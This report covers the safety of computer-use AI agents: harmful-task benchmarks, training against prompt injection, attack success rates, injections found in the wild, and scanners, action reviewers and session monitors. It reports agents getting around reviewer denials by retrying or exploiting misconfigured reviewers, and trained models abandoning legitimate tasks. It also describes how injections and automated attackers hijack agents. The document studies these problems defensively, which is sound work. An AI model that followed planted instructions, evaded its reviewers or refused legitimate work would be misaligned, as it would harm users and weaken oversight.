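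Some remedies made models refuse more often. Asking Seed-2.0-Pro to reflect on whether its output was harmful raised its refusal rate from 8.3% to 95.1% on the recorded paths, but each task then took about 2.7 times as much time and text. A short safety reminder in the prompt added almost no time or text but helped far less. Strengthening the internal features linked to harm in two open models raised their refusal rate from zero to roughly 60% but made them slightly worse at ordinary tasks.

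None of this restricts a person who downloads an open model and runs it at home. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B fits on one consumer graphics card and took 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for people. So a provider that refuses a scammer's job prevents the scam only if the scammer has no good substitute, and one already exists for simple posting and messaging.

### Harm spread over ordinary steps

In most of the phone tasks, a careful reader of the whole instruction could find the harm. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where each step is plausible on its own and the harm appears only when the steps are combined. A typical task looks like debugging or maintenance. The agent finds an incomplete file and a failing check, and it can make the check pass only by completing something harmful.

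The benchmark has 2,653 such tasks in ten categories of harm, including stealing data, destroying files and keeping hidden access to a machine. Most involve files, code and commands, so they are more like using a command line than clicking through a website. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the full record of each run and judged whether the agent had done harm.

This paper's most widely quoted figure will probably be the 73.63% attack success rate in Claude Code. That rate is for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, so it doesn't measure the refusal training of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers had also used Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code to filter out tasks that didn't run properly, which may have favored tasks this combination could complete.

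How often a model did harm depended heavily on the software around it. Kimi-K2 did harm in 24.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Three of the six models tested in both did harm more often in Claude Code, including GLM-4.6, whose 82.9% was the highest rate in the study. These results don't support Feng and colleagues' description of rates as consistently higher in OpenClaw. Developers who choose a model for its refusal scores should repeat the test in their own product, with their own prompts and tools.

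Splitting a job between models makes the problem worse. Some agents use one model to plan and another to operate the screen. The second model receives instructions such as "attach this file" and "press send" without the reasons for them, so it can't refuse the plan behind them. The best evidence for this comes from a benchmark of tasks with harmless instructions.

### Harmless instructions in harmful surroundings

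Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 desktop tasks in which the user asks for something innocent. In some, the danger is already on the screen, such as a fake login page. In others, it comes from doing what the user asked, such as sending someone outside the company a document that turns out to contain passwords. The benchmark, OS-BLIND, counts only actual harm, so an agent that opens a phishing page passes as long as it doesn't enter any personal information.

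Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of these tasks, and most of the other agents exceeded 90%. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, causing harm in 54.7% of tasks where the danger was in the environment and 40.4% of tasks where it came from the agent's own actions. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if any run was harmful, so the rates for a single run would be lower. The Claude models date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several since.

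When the researchers rewrote the same tasks with openly malicious instructions, harm fell substantially, so the models could recognize these dangers if the user named them. Ding and colleagues found that safety behavior appeared mostly in the first few steps and rarely returned later. In the phone study, GPT-5.4-medium refused twice as often over a whole task as at its first step. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a refusal at the third step counts as early in Ding and colleagues' study but late in the phone study, and the phone instructions contained a harmful goal from the beginning.

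Having GPT-5 plan the task while Sonnet 4.5 operated the screen raised Sonnet's rate from 73.0% to 92.7%. Even when the researchers gave Sonnet all the subtasks joined together, it couldn't work out what the user had originally wanted.

Refusal is often the wrong response to these tasks. If a user asks the agent to sign in to a bank and the agent lands on a fake page, it should leave and find the real one. Refusing outright avoids the theft but leaves a legitimate job undone, yet OS-BLIND's main score gives a refusal the same credit as finding the real page.

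### Training on pairs of safe and hazardous tasks

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to finish ordinary tasks, to avoid a hazard and carry on if a safe route remained, and to refuse if the goal was harmful or no safe route existed.

The SCOPE method starts with an ordinary desktop task and a program that checks whether the agent has completed it. A second version keeps the same goal and adds a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or an imitation website. The agent earns full credit on the second version only if it completes the task without ever triggering the hazard. Because the two versions are alike, the model can't do well by treating a whole type of task as dangerous.

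The training set had 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks, 460 in which an agent spotted a hazard and finished safely, and 81 refusals. After training on all of them, the model completed 49.7% of tasks on the original OSWorld benchmark, up from 41.8%. It avoided harm on 66.3% of OS-BLIND tasks, up from 5.0%. Further training on ordinary tasks raised the OSWorld completion rate to 54.2% and lowered the OS-BLIND harm-avoidance rate only to 64.3%.

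Most of the safety improvement came from the 81 refusals. When Kang and colleagues left them out, harm avoidance fell to 13.0%. Replacing the examples of safe completion with more refusals gave no further protection (harm avoidance was 66.7%) and cut success on ordinary tasks to 43.2%. A few clear refusals seem to teach a model that it is allowed to stop.

The 66.3% safety figure on OS-BLIND counts an agent as avoiding harm whether it works around the danger, refuses or gets stuck. The benchmark's instructions are harmless, and refusal examples produced most of the gain, so some of the improvement probably comes from the model abandoning tasks it should have finished another way. Its OSWorld scores also rose, which shows that it did not start abandoning tasks everywhere. How much of the 66.3% reflects good judgment is unknown.

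### One posting job, two customers

Suppose a developer sells an agent that posts short texts on travel sites, and two hotels use it. Each uploads a spreadsheet of 200 recommendations with a name beside each, and asks the agent to post them. The first hotel collected its recommendations from guests who agreed to let the hotel post them on a site that allows this. The second hotel's manager wrote all 200 and made up the guests.

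The two managers' requests, spreadsheets and clicks can be identical. The model can't detect the fraud from a single step, because posting one recommendation is harmless in either case, or from all 200, because honest marketing also comes in bulk. If the second manager had asked the model to invent the guests, the request would have revealed the fraud, but the manager had already invented them before the session began.

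Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 requests like this are honest and 100 are fraudulent. A model that refuses 90% of them stops 90 frauds and turns away 810 honest hotels, while one that refuses 10% stops 10 frauds and turns away 90 honest hotels. At any refusal rate, the model blocks nine honest customers for each fraudulent one, because that is the ratio among the requests, and the same reasoning applies to any other mix. Training can improve that ratio only if honest and fraudulent requests differ in some way the model can detect.

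If the model asked whether real guests wrote the texts, both the honest hotel and the fraudulent one would say yes. Accepting this answer would help the fraud, but rejecting it would deny help to the honest hotel. Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more inclined than Opus 5 to accept such answers.

Benchmarks have the same problem. Sun and colleagues sensibly label a task by whether its outcome breaks a rule, but the person who writes the label knows that the reviews are fake, and the model has to respond without that information. If a test included only the second hotel, a model that refused both hotels would score 100%, and nobody would see that it had refused the first.

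Attaching a condition to the task works better than training the model to refuse more or less often. For example, the agent could agree to post a guest review only with a line saying that the hotel submitted it. An honest hotel would lose little by this, but an invented review would be much less useful once readers knew where it came from. It would still mislead anyone who believed that the guest existed.

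To tell the hotels apart, someone has to check whether the named guests ever stayed there. That information is in the hotels' booking records, which the model doesn't have. The developer could ask for a booking number with each text and check a sample of the numbers before the job reaches the model.

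## Training models to ignore instructions planted in what they read

Refusal training prepares a model for a user who asks for something harmful. In prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from a third party, who plants it in what the model reads. Providers train models to ignore such instructions and continue with the user's task. Like refusal training, this training is built into the model.

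### Why a model can take a web page for its user

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, the small units that software divides text and images into. When the travel firm's agent opens a hotel's page, the sequence contains the firm's standing instructions, the clerk's request, a record of the clicks so far and the latest screenshot. The model processes all of it together to produce its next output.

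The provider's software labels these parts. One marker shows where the clerk's message begins, and another shows that a screenshot came from a tool. The model receives these labels as more input. It has learned to give them weight, but nothing inside it strictly prevents a sentence in a screenshot from steering what it does next.

Databases used to have a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This fix doesn't work for a language model, because it has to understand the customer's email to book the right flight, and it uses the same ability to understand an order hidden in that email.

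The labels are also coarse in computer use, where a single screenshot can show the browser's own buttons, the airline's form, an advertisement and a stranger's review, all under one label. Web pages also contain many legitimate instructions. An airline's form tells every visitor to choose a date and enter a passport number, so an agent that ignored all instructions on a page could not book a flight. The agent has to judge whether following each instruction serves the clerk's request.

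### How injection differs from a jailbreak or a lie

In a jailbreak, unlike an injection, the user is the attacker. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an early study of automated attacks, describes jailbreaks as attempts to get severely unsafe output, while an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, even a reply in another language. That makes injections hard to spot from the output alone. For example, forwarding an email is normal for an office agent, but it can be the result of an injection if the user never asked for it.

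OpenAI uses the term more broadly. It calls an attack "direct" when a user tries to override the developer and "indirect" when the instruction comes from third-party content. A clerk who tells the agent to ignore the firm's spending limit is making a direct attack. Models usually score much better on direct attacks, so anyone comparing figures should check which kind they describe. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

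This kind of training doesn't help against false information, such as a false price. If a fake travel site advertises the flight for 40 euros and the agent pays, it has followed the clerk's instructions on the basis of a false belief. There was no rival instruction to ignore, and the same page could have fooled the clerk. Many attacks combine a lie with an instruction, such as a pop-up that claims the session has expired and asks for a password.

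### Ranking the sources of instructions

This training teaches the model to rank instructions by their source, a ranking OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text in a web page, file or email has no authority of its own. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source.

A provider can teach this with examples in which planted instructions conflict with the user's request. Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of hotel reviews, and one review contains an order to open the firm's email account. The model earns a reward for summarizing the reviews and leaving the account alone. Training should also include examples in which the model should follow a stranger's request, because a model trained only on the first kind would probably learn to ignore too much. If the customer's email asks for an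 aisle seat, the agent should book one, because the clerk told it to act on that email.

OpenAI says it trains Astra on a large and varied set of cases that show how the company's published rules apply, including how to identify and resist injections. It aims to help the model develop judgment that carries over to new situations.

The ranking helps only if the model correctly recognizes where a piece of text came from. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, found a class of direct attack that imitates the model's own private reasoning, so that the attacker's text resembles a conclusion the model has already reached. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

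### Training against an automated attacker

People can write good attacks, but not enough of them to train a model. Automating the work was hard at first because attackers have so many different goals that no single scoring rule can measure whether an attack has worked. The 2024 study got around this by generating the scoring rules automatically too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which the company was using by December 2025 to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

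GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the idea. Each training exercise specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or a banner on a page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red tries an attack, observes the defending model's response, and tries again. It is rewarded for causing a genuine failure. The defending models train at the same time and are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks as they improve. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It does not make GPT-Red available to the public.

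Rewarding the defender for finishing the task is important. If a model abandoned its work whenever it saw suspicious text, anyone who could post a hotel review could stop the travel firm's agent from booking that hotel. OpenAI reports that it also tested for excessive refusal, and that the training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public injection contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios, and it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. It also attacked a real target, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office built by Andon Labs. Given a description of the system and a close simulation to practice on, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it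 for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

The technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026) notes that the attacker has had less training in multimodal settings, which go beyond text, and in attacks that unfold over several exchanges. A computer-use agent that works from screenshots sees injected instructions as images, often many screens into a task. A model hardened by GPT-Red may therefore have had less practice against such attacks than its overall score suggests.

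Google also attacks its own models repeatedly. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini with attacks that adapt to its defenses, because an agent that can read a user's data and call tools may also have to read text from strangers.

### From the 2025 benchmarks to GPT-6 Astra

Two independent benchmarks from 2025 give a baseline for how often planted instructions work. WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues, placed them in posts and comments that any user could have written, on copies of real websites. Agents began following the instructions in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The researchers called this "security by incompetence". RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues, combined websites with a full desktop. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did what the attacker wanted 42.9% of the time and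 OpenAI's Operator 7.6%.

Incompetence is poor protection against attacks because agents become more capable. An agent that can now finish a long office task can also finish a long task for an attacker, so a fall in attack success rates since 2025 has to come from better resistance.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that when GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on the indirect test, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

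OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach in training Astra, so this test resembles its training. For a separate check, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan's benchmark used 1,810 of the contestants' attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools. After 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

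That is a threefold improvement, whereas OpenAI's own test found an eighteenfold one. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Gray Swan's attacks had already worked on at least one model, and a success rate after 15 attempts is naturally higher than a rate for one. Still, the contrast suggests that some of Astra's gain is specific to the kind of attack GPT-Red produces. I would give the 8.5% more weight when choosing a model, because real attacks, like Gray Swan's, won't come from an attacker trained at OpenAI.

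### Anthropic's results by surface

Gray Swan ran a nearly identical benchmark on Claude, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that 0.1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 on the first attempt and 1.0% after 15. In Anthropic's comparison, which predates Astra's release by two days, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general misuse filters but without its protections against injection. Fable was most vulnerable in computer use, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding.

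Scores on such a benchmark can change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In September the figure was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison and begun testing with its misuse filters on.

A fixed set of attacks can also overstate the robustness of a model that has learned to recognize them. Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. For coding, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new models. For computer use, it also optimizes the attacker against the test cases themselves. The browser test is less demanding in this respect because it reuses attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

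The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the models ran with extended reasoning on and without the separate checks that scan incoming content for injections.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.3% (7 of 40) |
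| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Browser, reused attacks | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |

No model was best at resisting every kind of attack. Sonnet 5 resisted coding and browser attacks better than the other models but computer-use attacks worse. No surface was reliably safer than the others either, since computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest surface on Gray Swan's benchmark but its strongest against Shade. A developer therefore can't learn much from a coding score about how well an agent will resist attacks while operating a desktop program.

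The attacker's strength makes an even bigger difference. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded against Opus 5 over 90% of the time, compared with under 3% for the weaker version. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attempt in Anthropic's coding test, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test that allows more leeway than it expects attackers to have in practice, because Shade is optimized against the same scenarios used in the test.

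In Fable 5.1's coding results, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's misuse filters flags a request as possible dangerous cybersecurity work, it can send the request to Opus 4.8 to answer instead. About 64% of requests in the stronger coding test were rerouted this way. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and no attack succeeded in any of them. The safeguard against malicious users therefore sent much of the work to a model that outsiders could hijack more easily.

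This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. The filter reacts to content that looks like hacking, so it may have diverted the most aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with the milder ones. The diversion mattered less in computer use, where it affected 10% of requests and accounted for one of the two successful attacks.

### What repeated attempts add up to

A low failure rate can still give an attacker good odds if they can easily make many attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula gives the following results for OpenAI's two indirect injection rates.

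| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 32% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

By this calculation, an attacker needs about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Sol, and about 330 against Astra. That helps the defender, but sending 330 emails costs almost nothing.

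The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but the published tests contradict this. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Under the calculation's assumption, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%. 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's current computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts on each of the other three.

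The simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, becomes less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5 as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula predicts about 38% within ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99% within 100, which is far too high.

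The likely explanation is that some combinations of task and attack work quite often and others hardly ever do. Against Claude Fable 5, for example, 2.50% of Shade's computer-use attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Shade would have broken practically every scenario within 200 attempts, but it broke only six of the 14.

Suppose, for example, that Astra's 0.21% was an average across tasks, with 98% of them immune and attacks on the other 2% succeeding 10.5% of the time. After 100 attempts on each task, an attacker would have succeeded on about 2% of tasks, not the 19% that the simple formula gives. But on any one of the weak tasks, the attacker would have had a nearly even chance of succeeding within six attempts. The low average is no reassurance to a firm with a weak task, and a firm can find out whether its task is weak only by testing its own agent on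 it.

If a thousand agents run the same model in the same software and read the same email, their chances of being fooled are not independent. Text that fools one of them will probably fool many, which makes a single success more valuable to the attacker.

Anthropic argues that real attackers are worse off than Shade because they don't know exactly how the target works, and repeated attempts raise their risk of being noticed. This is convincing for a firm's private, custom-built agent, but less so for a product anyone can buy, since an attacker can practice on their own copy and send the victim only the attack that worked. GPT-Red beat the vending machine in much the same way, after practicing on a simulation.

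### Injections found in the wild

Most known attacks come from researchers and contests. Some of the documented cases outside them are closer to cheating than to theft. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers on a public preprint site with hidden instructions telling any AI that reviewed them to be positive. The instructions were in white text or tiny type so that human readers wouldn't notice them. Nikkei did not show that they won anyone a better review.

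An incident in February 2026 did more damage. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI assistant to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that text in a report's title could steer the assistant and give an attacker a way to get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later, someone published an unauthorized version that installed a second AI agent on the computers of people who downloaded it.

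Neither case involved an agent controlling a computer through its screen, but an agent that books travel and reads reviews and emails is exposed in the same way as Cline's assistant, since both read text that any stranger can write. Known cases are also a poor guide to how often these attacks happen, because a firm whose agent leaks a passport scan may never learn why, and has little reason to publicize it if it does.

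### How far training can go

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of prompt injection, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, made a similar point the following April in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that this isn't a technical problem you "solve" and move on from.

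Models have since improved faster than these statements might suggest. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports a rate of 0.43% against the later Claude Mythos Preview. The rate against Fable 5.1 in September was 0.07%. The attackers may have changed between tests, so the exact ratio means little, but changes in the test alone probably don't explain a drop this large. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

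Schneier's sentence is about security, though, which requires more than a low rate of successful attacks. A secure system holds up against someone who keeps looking for an exception, so the stronger Shade is the relevant test. It broke at least 36 of the 40 coding scenarios for every Claude model Anthropic tested.

If a model resists all of 2,826 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker could invent other kinds.

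Another difficulty, which more training data may not remove, is that users don't always say how far an agent may act on what it reads. Suppose the customer's email asks for the Edinburgh flight and also for the invoices from a colleague's last trip. The second request could be a routine favor between a travel firm and a corporate client, or an attempt to get someone else's personal data. The clerk told the agent to act on the email but never said whether that covered requests like this. Ranking sources doesn't settle whether to send the invoices, because the request comes from a source the clerk chose to trust. A better model will guess correctly more often, and a good one will check with the clerk.

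Human assistants can also be fooled by what they read, and some pay fraudulent invoices, but firms employ them anyway. Unlike human assistants, a thousand agents can share one weakness, and an attacker can look for it in private with very little effort or money. So the improvement from training is worth having, but a firm can't treat it as a guarantee. The harm from the remaining failures depends largely on what the agent can access when it is fooled, which the developer decides.

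## Automatic checks on screens and proposed actions

A company finishes training a model before releasing it, so the training can't be adjusted to what happens during a particular booking. Providers and developers therefore add separate software that checks the agent while it works.

Suppose a hotel review contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's passport scan to a stranger. An injection scanner could catch the instruction when the screenshot of the review reaches the provider. If the scanner misses it, an action check could flag the email when the model proposes to click "Send". A session monitor reviews the whole run and could detect that an agent asked to book a flight has opened a folder of passport scans.

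A scanner that looks for instructions planted on the screen can't detect when the clerk pays with a former customer's card or the agent misreads a date, because nobody has planted anything. Action checks and session monitors can catch some of these cases.

### Scanning what the model reads

By default, Anthropic runs classifiers that scan whatever the computer-use tool returns, such as screenshots, for injections. When they detect a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. In the hotel example, Claude should compare the instruction with the clerk's request and find that the clerk never asked it to email a passport.

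In 2025, Anthropic described a different response, in which the model prompted the user for confirmation before its next action. This involved a person whom the hidden text had not influenced. The current version warns the model but leaves the decision to it, even though it is the attacker's target. However, this version can work when nobody is available to answer.

Developers can have the scan turned off by contacting Anthropic's support team. Anthropic says the protection may not suit products without a human in the loop. That reason made sense when the model had to ask a person, but it is weaker now. Turning the scan off is also riskiest for these products, because nobody is watching them.

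Google's scan checks each screenshot for hidden adversarial instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. The scan is off unless the developer enables it, and Google offers it only with Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models. Google's shortest sample request doesn't include the setting, so a firm that starts from that sample gets no scan unless it adds the setting itself.

Blocking is firmer than Anthropic's response because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But it lets anyone who can post a review stop the agent, which is also the drawback of a model that abandons its work at any suspicious text.

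Neither company's developer guide gives figures for how often its scanner catches an injection or flags a harmless page. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, ran a very small test of Claude's API with its default classifiers on, using ten injection tasks they considered hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed the user's task every time. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an impersonator whose email address resembled a colleague's.

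The test measured the model and the classifiers together, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed. But Sonnet 5's two failures suggest that a scanner that searches for planted commands may miss an attack that looks like ordinary office email, such as a request for a sales report from someone who appears to be a colleague.

### Judging the proposed action

Google also has an internal safety system that classifies each action its model proposes as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked. The built-in policies cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, consent banners and legal terms. For the travel agent, clicking "Pay" would fall under the policy on payments, and accepting the airline's conditions under the one on legal terms. A request for confirmation comes with a short explanation that the application can show to the user.

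Developers can disable some of these policies. For example, a firm whose agent archives old log files could turn off the policy on changing data. Google treats a disabled policy setting as a preference and may still require confirmation, so it tells developers to handle safety decisions whatever their settings.

The decision reaches the developer's application as a message, and the application has to act on it. In Google's sample code, the function that handles confirmations prints the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would automatically approve every action that needed confirmation, which Google's terms forbid.

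OpenAI uses a signal called a pending safety check, which the application must resolve before it continues. In OpenAI's example of an agent that looks up a parcel, a pending check stops the run. Developers can add code that asks a person for approval instead, but OpenAI advises doing so only if the application can handle these checks.

Pending safety checks may not cover code execution, the method OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model writes scripts. OpenAI's guide mentions these checks in connection with the computer tool, through which a model returns structured clicks and keystrokes. The sample code for code execution passes the model's script to the developer's sandbox with no step for a pending check.

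The guide doesn't state whether code execution has an equivalent signal, so a firm that switches to it should assume there is none and write its own check.

An approval can also go out of date if the page changes between the check and the click, for example if "Pay now" replaces a harmless button. OpenAI's parcel example therefore checks the click's position twice, once for approval and again just before the mouse moves.

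| Check | What it examines | What happens after a flag | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's injection scan | Results from the computer-use tool | Claude checks whether the instruction came from the user | On by default; developers can opt out through support |
| Google's injection scan | Screenshots | Google blocks execution | Off by default; developers can turn it on |
| Google's action check | Proposed actions | The application asks the user or halts | Developers can disable some policies |
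| OpenAI's pending safety checks | Actions requested through the computer tool | The application stops or asks a person | The developer's code decides how to respond |

### Using a second model as the reviewer

A person can't approve every click in a task with hundreds of steps, so some products use a model to review actions instead. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this feature is called Auto-review. According to OpenAI's system card, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside a defined sandbox. If it classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything substantially similar.

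Agents don't always obey when a reviewer denies an action. OpenAI tested this with office tasks that began just after Auto-review had denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts. A denial message alone won't stop every agent, so software needs to enforce the reviewer's decisions.

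Auto-review seems to help much more with models that often behave in unintended ways than with those that rarely do. The technology blog Tenten reports that on OpenAI's internal computer-use benchmark, auto-review lowered the rate of unintended behavior from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol, a drop of about four-fifths, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra, a drop of a quarter.

OpenAI's system card gives different figures for a similar test. OpenAI gave the models adversarial tasks in email, messaging, sales and other workplace software. The instructions were ambiguous, but each task could be completed safely. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions that tell the agent when to ask the user.

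| Harmful outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Auto-review, because the agent itself reads the confirmation policy, while Auto-review is a separate model. Still, both additions helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little, perhaps because the mistakes a careful model still makes are the ones that look reasonable.

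Anthropic offers automatic review in Cowork, its product for delegating office tasks. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude reviews each action before it runs and blocks any it considers unsafe. After blocking an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. In another mode, "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions, although Claude still asks before permanently deleting files. The user can switch to manual approval for sensitive work.

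It is unclear how much of this protection covers clicks on the user's own screen. Anthropic says the automatic mode reviews each action, but warns that computer use lacks the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools. Claude asks before it first uses each application, but clicking a link can open one the user hasn't approved. Anthropic gives no error rates for the automatic reviewer.

A travel firm that builds its own agent on an API, rather than using a finished product such as Cowork or Codex, has to supply its own reviewer. Research on guardrail models gives some idea of how well that reviewer might work.

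### How well guardrail models judge actions

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails, which are models that examine each action before it runs. People labeled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and had to choose the right label.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose correctly 79.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini made no mistakes on 49 steps from ordinary tasks, but it was right only half the time on 58 steps from tasks to which the researchers had added a hazard.

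In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also holds history from other sites. Deleting everything fulfills the request but also destroys records the user never mentioned. Each task had a safe solution, and the agent could complete the original version, which did not contain the hazard.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran 45 hazardous tasks from start to finish, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. When Gemini blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could try again up to twice.

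| Result | Without a guardrail | With Gemini as guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | not applicable | 4.4% |

The number of tasks completed unsafely fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. A difference of two tasks could be due to chance.

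This effect is much weaker than the one Tenten reports for Auto-review with Sol, perhaps because the models and tasks differ. A single click can be enough to reveal an unauthorized payment, but a click on "Delete" looks right when the user has asked the agent to delete something. To flag that click, the guardrail has to detect what else is in the list, which the agent has just failed to do. Both models in this test are also about a year old, so a newer guardrail might do better.

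### Watching the whole session

OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that looks for misalignment, which here means an agent acting outside the user's instructions. OpenAI says the monitor covers all tool use in Astra's external deployment, with some limits that depend on how a developer connects. It reads the conversation, the model's private reasoning and its actions, looking for signs such as an unauthorized transfer of sensitive data or destructive changes nobody requested.

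If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some OpenAI products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. In the API, a conversation that the monitor stops can't be resumed, so a travel firm could be left with a flight it has paid for and no hotel booking. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams.

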